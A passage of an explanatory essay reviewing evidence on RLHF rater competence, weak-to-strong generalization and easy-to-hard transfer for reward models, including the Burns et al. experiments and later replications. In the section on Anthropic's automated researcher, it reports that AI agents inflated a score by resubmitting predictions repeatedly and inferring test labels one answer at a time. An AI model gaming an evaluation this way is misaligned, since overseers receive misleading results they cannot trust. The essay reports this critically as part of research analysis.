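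How hard a long run is to judge depends on what the developer asks. People mostly agree on whether an agent succeeded when the result is visible on a screen. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students who watched recordings of agents operating a phone agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the task was done. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), they agreed 89% to 99% of the time about agents operating a computer. Raw percentages can overstate agreement, since two people who each mark 90% of runs as failures at random will agree on 82% of them. But agreement in the computer study stayed high after correcting for chance.

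Raters have much more trouble finding the step where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the root cause of failures in long runs. Two students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found only moderate agreement on which steps contained errors, even though its annotators had to cite evidence, and concluded that the task is "genuinely hard for humans".

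Whether raters are weaker than the model matters little if training rewards only the visible result. It matters more if a developer wants ratings of individual steps, or if the result can look right and still be wrong. A rater can easily check whether a phone agent set an alarm, but a large program may appear to work and contain a flaw that raters could find only by checking how the agent built it. In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved many incorrect programs after running them, and those programs were far smaller than the ones agents write now.

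### Hiring better raters

Developers can respond by recruiting more competent raters. OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them mainly for sensitivity and judgment about harm. Two years later, the contractors who reviewed code for CriticGPT had years of programming experience, and a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of their critique ratings. For *GDPval*, OpenAI required at least four years in the relevant occupation, a video interview, a background check and a quiz. But *GDPval* is a test of models, not a source of training data, so it doesn't show that professionals this qualified rate the answers used in training.

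OpenAI has also given reviewers AI help. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than they did alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. In 2024 the company said it was starting to bring similar models into its RLHF rating process. It has since written on its alignment blog about an AI reviewer that automatically checks every proposed code change inside the company. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which a rater looking at a single answer often can't do. OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms, even though this makes it miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many.

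OpenAI evidently treats raters' competence as a limit on training and is willing to pay for more competent raters. It would have less reason to do so if it trusted models to generalize correctly despite any mistake in the ratings. But this doesn't refute the weak-to-strong view, since correct labels can be worth buying even when a model would overcome many of the wrong ones. Specialists also solve only part of the problem, because a specialist who has ten minutes to grade a day's work will still have to guess about most of it, even with the knowledge other raters lack.

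Raters' competence therefore varies considerably by task. The evidence for the entries on everyday questions and hidden faults is less direct than the evidence for the others.

| Kind of task | Can the rater produce it? | Can the rater judge it with time? | Can the rater judge it in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | Usually, though often worse than the model | Yes, by looking up facts | Mostly, with frequent disagreement |
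| Literary prose | Trained writers can | Depends on whose taste sets the standard | General readers barely agree with one another |
| Short programs | Programmers can | Probably, with tests and the right expertise | Experienced contractors miss many subtle bugs |
| Advanced proofs | Only specialists can | Specialists usually can, unless the proof is too convoluted | Only if the developer hires specialists |
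| Professional documents | Specialists can, about as well as the best models of 2025 | Specialists agree about 71% of the time | Only if the developer pays for an hour or more |
| Agent tasks with a visible result | Usually, but more slowly | Yes | Usually |
| Long agent tasks with hidden faults | Specialists can, over hours or days | Unknown | Probably not |

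## What the weak-to-strong experiments show about reward models

Raters misjudge some of the work they grade, so it matters whether a reward model trained on their choices repeats or corrects their mistakes. The main evidence comes from experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, because one task used the comparisons that had been used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On this task, large models gained much less from a small model's labels than they did on standard language tests.

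### Language tests, chess puzzles and ChatGPT's comparisons

Burns and colleagues had smaller models label data for larger ones in many combinations of sizes. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

The language tests used 22 public datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and text sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned every item into a yes-or-no question and balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they had many orders of magnitude more compute than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

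In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students worse than the same pretrained model without any finetuning.

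In the ChatGPT comparison task, a model read a conversation and two possible responses and predicted which one a human rater had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when their supervisors were fairly close to them in size.

Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question. Models may learn more from pretraining about the answers to language tests than about raters' preferences. A large model may already be able to identify grammatical sentences, but it can't learn from web text how much hedging OpenAI wanted its raters to reward.

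### A loss that rewards confidence

Training on weak labels pulls a student towards its supervisor's answer even when the student had a better one. To weaken this pull, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. The student then trains towards a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x),$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is. Over the first fifth of training it rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

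Suppose the supervisor's probability of "yes" is 70% and the student's is 20%. Plain training raises the student's probability towards 70%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the student's 20% is rounded to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so the student's answer stays "no".

This confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Students recovered almost the whole gap on many of the datasets. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. The method also used some knowledge of the answers, because Burns and colleagues had balanced the questions in advance and set a matching cut-off for rounding, so that half of each batch counted as "yes".

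Ordinary RLHF has no such term. The standard loss trains a reward model only to match raters' choices, so the results of plain training better indicate what ordinary RLHF does. The 80% figure suggests how much a developer might gain by changing the method.

### Improving the reward models

For preference data, a different method worked best. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of all the responses in the dataset, without using the raters' preferences, and then trained it on the weak labels. They hoped that the first step would make the qualities of a response more salient to the model. It raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

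Ordinary RLHF already does something similar, since developers usually start the reward model from one finetuned on demonstrations, as Burns and colleagues note. A PGR of 20% to 30% may therefore be a fairer estimate for ordinary practice than 10%. But that range could be too high, because people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, which would have shown the student what good ones look like.

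The highest figure, 30% to 40%, also required stopping each run at the point where the student did best on the true labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because a developer who depends on weak labels has no true ones. They also tried a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one, which helped in chess but not in predicting preferences.

### Which mistakes the students copied

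Stopping early helped because students that trained for longer began to learn their supervisors' mistakes. This overfitting happened during the first pass through the data, whereas models usually overfit by memorizing examples they have seen many times. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the ChatGPT preference data often rose and then fell well before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference data and 15 on the language tests.

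Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so these students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that, on the language tests, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though training rewarded them for matching every label. On ChatGPT's comparisons, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors. Pessimists would expect the largest students to copy most faithfully, since they have the most capacity.

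Large models may find a small model's mistakes hard to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this by varying the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers. The student barely improved on it. When they put the same number of mistakes in the labels at random, the student did much better than its labels.

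In the most extreme experiment, every prompt included a sentence that gave away the supervisor's answer. Copying the supervisor then required no skill, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it was about 0.05, compared with around 0.8 on the original questions.

### Human choices as the answer key

In the experiment with ChatGPT's data, Burns and colleagues trained the ceiling model on human raters' choices and scored every model by how often it predicted those choices. So a PGR of 10% means that the large model closed a tenth of the gap between the small model and the ceiling in predicting what raters would choose. The large model was marked wrong if it picked the better response where the rater had picked the worse one.

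This could distort the score considerably. Imagine raters who always pick the worse response on 10% of pairs, because it is longer, and who pick the better response five times out of six on the rest. They are right 75% of the time. A ceiling model that has learned both their good judgment and their weakness for length would predict 85% of their choices, but a flawless judge of quality would predict only 75%. If the weak supervisor predicts 65%, the flawless judge's PGR is

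$$\frac{75 - 65}{85 - 65} = 0.5.$$

The experiment therefore can't show whether a reward model is more accurate than its human raters. Burns and colleagues also didn't train an assistant against any of their reward models. They treated an accurate reward model as the goal, and left for later whether reinforcement learning would exploit its remaining errors. As the earlier example of proofs showed, a model can still go badly wrong when it is trained against a reward model that misjudges 1% of outputs.

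### What the 10% implies

The result can still bear on ordinary RLHF by analogy. The small model stands for human raters, and the human choices in the experiment stand for the judgments of an ideal rater, whom no developer has. Suppose that raters are right 75% of the time and that a reward model trained on ideal labels would be right 90% of the time. With a PGR of 10%, the same model trained on the raters' labels would be right 76.5% of the time.

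An improvement of 1.5 percentage points gives some support to the modest version of the view that RLHF is already weak-to-strong training, because the reward model would have corrected a few mistakes. It counts against the strong version, which holds that post-training would fail without this kind of correction, because so small an improvement would hardly be enough to prevent that failure. Even a PGR of 30% would raise the reward model only to 79.5%.

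People who think raters are competent would reject the analogy, since they regard the human labels as the good ones, but they can take the result literally. When the large model was trained on a small model's labels instead of the raters', it gained only about 10% of the improvement over the small model that the raters' labels would have given it. If labels only had to indicate which task people wanted, the small model's labels should have worked nearly as well. The raters' choices evidently contained information that the large model didn't already have, although some of it may have concerned OpenAI's instructions or the raters' habits rather than the quality of the responses.

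Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, and the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less. Pessimists can point out that students still copied mistakes and got worse with more training. Their best answer to the favorable results is that human mistakes are easier to copy than a small model's.

### Whether raters' mistakes resemble a small model's

Burns and colleagues raise this possibility because pretraining makes human errors familiar to a model. A preference for long or agreeable answers is especially easy for a model to represent. A reward model may correct such mistakes in its raters' judgments even less often than the student models corrected their supervisors' mistakes, and in the worst case it becomes a human simulator.

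Human ratings also contain a lot of random error, however, because different people judge different pairs, often in a hurry. A small model's answers, by contrast, follow fixed rules. Random error is the easiest kind to overcome, so a reward model may beat individual raters by more than the analogy suggests, without correcting any errors the raters share.

The other difference that Burns and colleagues name is pretraining leakage, which means that the students had probably seen questions like the test questions during pretraining. They worry about this because superhuman models may need knowledge that nobody has written down. Models in today's RLHF have the same advantage as their students. For example, a rater without medical training supervises a model trained on medical textbooks. Leakage therefore makes the experiments more like ordinary RLHF but a worse guide to superhuman models. In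 the image experiment that avoided leakage, two students trained on AlexNet's labels still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third-graders supervise a strong model. In a similar test for RLHF, ordinary raters would compare programs or proofs, and researchers would train a reward model on their choices. The researchers would then score both the raters and the reward model against hidden tests or specialists' verdicts.

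### Why disagreement can be a good sign

Since training rewards imitation, it takes some explaining that a student improves on its supervisor at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor. If $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, then

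$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}).$$

The last term is the misfit, the distance that remains between the student and its training labels when training ends.

Suppose two differently worded versions of a question both deserve a score of 6, but the supervisor gives them 5 and 9. The student treats the two versions as equivalent and can only give them equal scores, so the closest it can get to the labels is 7 and 7. The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the student's is 1. The student's improvement of 4 equals its average squared misfit to the labels, (4 + 4)/2 = 4. If the supervisor had given both versions a 9, the student would have fitted the labels perfectly and had the same error as the supervisor.

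The proof is geometric. The functions the student can learn form a region in space, and the supervisor's labels are a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the labels. The region must be convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. If the true function is also in the region, the lines from the student to the labels and from the student to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows much as in Pythagoras's theorem.

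In practice, the region is convex if the developer trains only a network's last, linear layer. The student must also be able to represent the truth and have enough data to find the closest point. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately when the student can only come near the truth and has limited labels. But their theorem concerns numerical scores with squared error, and they say it doesn't cover classification.

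In experiments on synthetic data and on molecular properties such as solubility, the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor closely matched the misfit between them. Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles in the synthetic tests, so that the model with the poorer representation of the data learned from the better one. The misfit then matched the student's loss in accuracy. So disagreement is a good sign only if the student has a better representation of the data than its supervisor.

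*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the type of loss used for reward models. It also relaxes the convexity requirement, but this adds an error term that shrinks as the student combines more models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward learning directly, but its strong model is a two-layer network, far simpler than any language model.

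Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the effect to similarity between examples. A student corrects a wrong label if it can't fit the mistake without getting other examples wrong. This happens when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and the student treats neighbours alike. The paper's analysis also covers examples the supervisor left unlabelled, as OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to do with items beyond their expertise.

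By this account, a reward model can score a proof correctly even when a rater misjudged it, if other raters correctly judged many similar proofs. If raters prefer the longer proof throughout a subject, the labels on similar proofs are wrong too, and the reward model can fit the mistake without fitting those labels any worse.

A developer can measure the misfit without any true labels, by counting how often the reward model disagrees with the ratings it was trained on. But the developer can't tell from this count how much the reward model has improved on its raters, because some of the disagreements are corrections, some are the reward model's own errors, and some come from random noise in the ratings. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so noise could account for many of the disagreements in a case like that.

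Even with these theories, the mechanisms are still not fully understood, according to *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up at 75%. It explains the gain by complementary knowledge, where each model has knowledge the other lacks. The idea of complementary knowledge may describe raters and chat models better than "weak" and "strong" do, since a rater may know what people want from an answer while the model has knowledge of the subject.

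### Results on open models

EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise the larger Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

Attempts to increase the effect mostly failed. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it at this scale. Retraining a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers didn't reliably help, and neither did discarding labels that looked doubtful. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It also warns that developers would need a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision to check that a model had generalized as they wanted.

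*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* focuses on preference data, using six public datasets and two model families. Supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters labelled comparisons for students with 8 billion. With plain training, the students were more accurate than their supervisors in nine of 12 cases, with differences ranging from 3.1 percentage points worse to 4.9 points better.

The PGRs for the same 12 cases vary widely, from −89% to about 1,000%, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was often tiny. In one case, a student gained only 0.45 points but had a PGR of 173%, because the whole gap was about a quarter of a point. A PGR on preference data therefore means little without the size of the gap.

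In five cases PGR exceeded 100%, meaning the student predicted the datasets' choices better than an identical model trained on those choices. This may be because the supervisors gave probabilities instead of binary labels, which could have smoothed out some of the noise in the original labels. On average the students scored about one point below the ceiling. This weakens the literal reading of OpenAI's 10%, since here a large model trained on a small model's labels learned most of what it could have learned from the original ones.

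The students still beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on datasets other than the one they had trained on. They fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling, but only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. The other 5.2 would have remained if the students had learned from the first dataset's original labels. Reward models of this size evidently have trouble moving from one set of preferences to another, whether they train on weak or original labels. The confidence loss improved on plain training in six of the 12 original cases and did worse in the other six.

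### Anthropic's production test

Anthropic reported a much higher PGR on preference data in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on public comparisons of chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. This means their student model did almost as well as one trained on the original labels.

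The 0.97 figure is probably too high. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so they tried two of the methods on separate mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

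They then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. This method had scored 0.78 on the small models, where a different method scored 0.97. It first prompts the pretrained strong model to pick the better of two responses, varying the wording of the prompt and showing the responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the strong model's answer by Bayes' rule. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its answers are used to correct the labels again.

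For instance, suppose that a weak label favours response A, that labels on pairs like this one are right 60% of the time, and that the strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The probability that B is better is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73,$$

and the method overrules the label. If the strong model had given B only a 52% chance, the result would be about 0.42 and the label would stand.

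Sonnet 4's results resembled the second case. The best configuration improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they had it answer "A" or "B" in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

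The source of the weak labels isn't reported, so the test can't show how often ordinary RLHF corrects human raters. There may have been no improvement because Sonnet 4 had little to add to the labels, or because plain training had already drawn out its knowledge, as EleutherAI suggests for its language tests. The model's weak preferences favour the first explanation, but only if a one-letter answer is a fair measure of its knowledge.

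## What training on easy tasks does for hard ones

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels every example, well or badly. Raters in ordinary RLHF judge everyday questions fairly well, but they may skip harder prompts, as OpenAI told its contractors to do, or guess. If they pick the better of two answers only half the time, and their errors follow no pattern, their choices contain no information about which is better. The hard prompts are then effectively unlabelled, and success on them is easy-to-hard generalization.

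Generalization from easy tasks could explain success on hard ones without the model having to overcome wrong labels. This fits the view that raters are competent, because they would only need to be right about what they can judge. It is also an alternative to the strong version of the weak-to-strong view, since post-training might work on hard prompts even if the developer had discarded every doubtful rating. It doesn't help with mistakes that raters share, because those labels consistently push the model toward the wrong answer.

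### From school science to college physics

The most favourable evidence comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They used seven measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the lengths of the question and the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller language models predicted the answer. The hardest questions by one measure were often not the hardest by another.

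Their main metric is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the model's accuracy after training on easy questions, "hard" is its accuracy after training on hard ones, and "unsupervised" is its accuracy with no training examples. If unsupervised accuracy is 50%, and training on hard questions raises it to 60% while training on easy ones raises it to 58%, then SGR is 0.8.

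SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. The table gives results for Llama 2 70B, whose prompt contained only eight or ten solved examples.

| Questions | Easy training examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| Trivia (StrategyQA) | Combine one or two facts | Combine four or five facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
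| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | Two or three steps | Six to 11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Only the ARC result is precise. The interval for trivia includes zero, so judging by that set alone, training on easy examples may not have helped with hard questions. The other results are imprecise partly because there were few hard questions to test on (333 for GSM8K, compared with 1,588 for ARC). SGR, like PGR, also becomes unstable when the gap in its denominator is small.

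When Hase and colleagues gave Llama 2 eight worked solutions drawn from all difficulty levels, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight word problems are too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must have had the skill already. The researchers conclude that easy examples elicit knowledge from pretraining in a way that depends little on how hard the question is. They also checked whether the models had learned only the answer format, by using trivially simple examples in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

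Transfer weakened as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level questions, SGR was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third-grade science. This drop is modest given how much easier third-grade science is than college-level material.

Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models' pretraining data included some of the test questions with their answers. If it did, the easy examples may have prompted the models to recall memorized answers.

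### When hard labels are worse than none

A developer might still prefer to train on hard prompts if the alternative is to leave them out. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the labels are. If a yes-or-no label is wrong with probability $p$, and the errors are random, its average pull towards the right answer shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$. Roughly speaking, $n$ such labels are then worth

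$$n(1-2p)^2$$

correct ones. A hundred labels with a 10% error rate are worth about 64 correct labels, and a hundred with a 20% error rate about 36. At 50% they are worth nothing.

Hase and colleagues tested this trade-off on MMLU by mislabelling hard questions twice as often as easy ones. They trained a linear classifier on Llama 2's internal activations and tested it on college questions. Once at least 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the classifier did better on the college questions when trained on easy questions than when trained on hard ones. Error rates like these are realistic, since Hase and colleagues put experts' accuracy at no more than 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

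When the researchers assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending a given budget on easy labels usually led to higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels.

Random noise matters most when labels are scarce, and these experiments used a few hundred labels at most. A large developer could average out the noise by collecting more ratings. But where most raters make the same mistake, $p$ is above one half, and removing their labels would help even if nothing replaced them.

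### What the untrained model could already do

SGR measures improvement from the untrained strong model, whereas PGR measures it from the weak supervisor. The choice of baseline can change the verdict on the same experiment. Suppose that a weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly and a strong model answers 75% before any training. After training on the supervisor's labels, it answers 78%. With correct labels it would have reached 80%. Then

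$$\text{PGR} = \frac{78-60}{80-60} = 0.9, \qquad \frac{78-75}{80-75} = 0.6.$$

Weak supervision worked almost perfectly by the first measure, but by the second it achieved three fifths of the possible gain over a model that had seen no labels. PGR would still have been 0.75 if training had left the strong model at 75%, and 0.6 if training had lowered it to 72%.

Both baselines are valid. PGR is suitable for measuring how far a model ends up ahead of its supervisor. But the claim that RLHF depends on generalizing past raters is about what training on their labels contributes, so the fair comparison is with the same model before that training. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline for this reason, after finding that untrained strong models could greatly outperform trained weak ones.

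Even the untrained model may be too low a baseline, because a developer without human labels can do more than just ask the model a question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label examples itself, using a search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels, and compared it with one trained on production-grade human labels. Their average scores were comparable, though the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

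This result is good evidence for elicitation. It also weakens the argument that RLHF's success proves models correct their raters' mistakes, because if a model can reach a similar standard without the raters, its good answers don't show that it corrected any.

### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

Hase and colleagues trained models to answer questions. RLHF also needs a reward model to judge answers, and judging may generalize to hard tasks more readily than answering does. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They gave their models solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

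They trained open models called Llemma, with 7 or 34 billion parameters, to write solutions, and trained separate reward models to score them. Some reward models scored each step of a solution, some predicted whether the final answer was right, and some did both. For each problem, the researchers took many solutions, added up the scores of those that reached the same answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. For example, if three solutions arrive at 12 with scores of 0.2 each, and two arrive at 15 with scores of 0.7 each, a plain majority vote picks 12, but this weighted vote picks 15, by 1.4 to 0.6.

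With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. Plain majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for models of this size trained on easy problems. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on the harder problems, so the reward models were evidently still useful on problems harder than those they were trained on.

Results were weaker when Sun, Yu and colleagues used the reward models for training. The overall accuracy of their best 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Most of the gain came from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more problems out of roughly 260. With another training dataset, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%.

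In one run, adding hard questions to the training data made the model worse. The run used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Accuracy on hard problems was 16.0% after training on easy questions alone, but 10.7% when the training included hard questions, which only the reward model could judge. PPO did not show the same decline. A reward model can be good enough to improve a vote and still be too unreliable to train against, as in the earlier example of proofs that fool the reward model.

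The experiment also used a little information about hard problems. To decide when to stop training, the researchers checked accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels. A developer without correct answers for hard tasks couldn't do this.

Programming results were more encouraging. When a reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs for each interview-level problem, the share of problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with a single sample to 10.7%. A model trained on all levels solved 5.0% with one program per problem, though it would presumably also have gained from 16 attempts.

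These are still the most relevant easy-to-hard results for RLHF, because a reward model in RLHF also has to score outputs that no rater could judge. They suggest that a reward model trained only on correct labels can do this to some extent. They are less informative about reward models that learn taste or honesty, since the steps and answers scored here were simply right or wrong.

### Easy chess puzzles

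Burns and colleagues found a limit to easy-to-hard transfer in chess. They trained models on easy puzzles, trying six cutoffs between 800 and 1,300 Elo, and counted puzzles rated 2,000 or more as hard.

Training on easy puzzles improved overall accuracy on the test set. The benefit extended past the training range, often to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the trained models did about as well as the untrained model or slightly worse.

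The average clearly obscures a failure here. Easy chess puzzles may reward habits that mislead the model on hard ones. An easy puzzle might require taking an undefended queen, while a hard one might require giving up a queen to win the game. Burns and colleagues point out that the difficulty ratings are imperfect, because they describe the whole sequence of moves while the model predicts only the first, and because what is easy for people may be hard for a model.

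The language tests instead measured a question's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it reliably. Every label was correct, but accuracy generally improved when training included harder examples. Large models trained only on easy examples still often did well.

### Later tests of transfer

The models in these experiments are old, and later studies disagree about how far easy training goes. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer than Hase and colleagues did. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ solves question $i$ is

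$$P = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that reward models use. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

They divided each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, finetuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on those from about the middle of the range upwards. When the gap in difficulty was wide, finetuning sometimes lowered a model's accuracy. Training on one ARC group had almost no effect on accuracy on the others, and training on one GSM8K group helped Qwen models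 moderately but mostly did not help Llama models.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to RLHF. The models were already instruction-tuned, so they had less knowledge left to elicit than the pretrained Llama 2, and further finetuning could easily harm them. The training groups were also small. ARC, for instance, had 1,170 questions, or 117 per group, and each model went through its group five times.

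The definition of difficulty matters even more. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones models find hard. On MATH, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. The prompts that raters can judge reliably are those that are easy for people, so they may include many that are difficult for the model. The transfer required in RLHF would then be less extreme than transfer from the easiest group to the hardest.

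Studies of reinforcement learning disagree as well. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) trained models on a tenth of the available problems, choosing the easiest, the hardest, a middle group or a random sample. The hardest problems gave the largest gains and the easiest did poorly. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained smaller models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found that training on only the easier problems matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset at every level of difficulty, with about 45% as many training steps. In one comparison, models of two sizes trained on GSM8K's school problems did better than models trained on MATH, by about 5% and 3%, on the MATH problems with numerical answers.

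Yadav and colleagues also found that training did not reliably help with the hardest problems, whether or not it included hard ones. Easy training matched full training on those problems because neither helped much, so the second result is less favourable to easy training than it sounds.

Both studies used an algorithm called GRPO, and its design may explain part of the disagreement. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose it answers eight times and has probability $q$ of being right each time. The chance of a group with both right and wrong answers is

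$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8.$$

This is about 99% when $q$ is one half and 57% when $q$ is 0.1, but only 8% when $q$ is 0.99 or 0.01. A question the model nearly always solves is therefore as uninformative as one it nearly always fails. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how easy questions soon stop contributing during training, while hard ones contribute only after the model happens to find a correct answer.

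A "hard" problem that helps a large model may be one it solves one time in ten, while a small model may never solve it. The advantage of hard problems also depends on having their correct answers, which raters lack. Easy prompts are less of a problem for RLHF than for GRPO with right-or-wrong scores, because a reward model can still score one correct answer higher than another.

The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 small problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain finetuning on written answers improved accuracy on the larger problems, and GRPO did best, though accuracy still fell as the problems grew. Kordi and colleagues used only plain finetuning, so they may have tested the method least likely to succeed.

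The evidence supports transfer to somewhat harder tasks, especially where the model has relevant knowledge from pretraining. The evidence is much weaker for the hardest tasks, where chess models failed to improve, mathematics models solved a few more problems at best, and finetuned models sometimes got worse. Ratings on easy tasks could therefore explain much of what chat models do slightly beyond their raters' competence. When models do well on tasks far beyond that competence, other causes are more likely, such as better pretraining or training on correct answers to hard problems.

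### Harder tasks and other subjects

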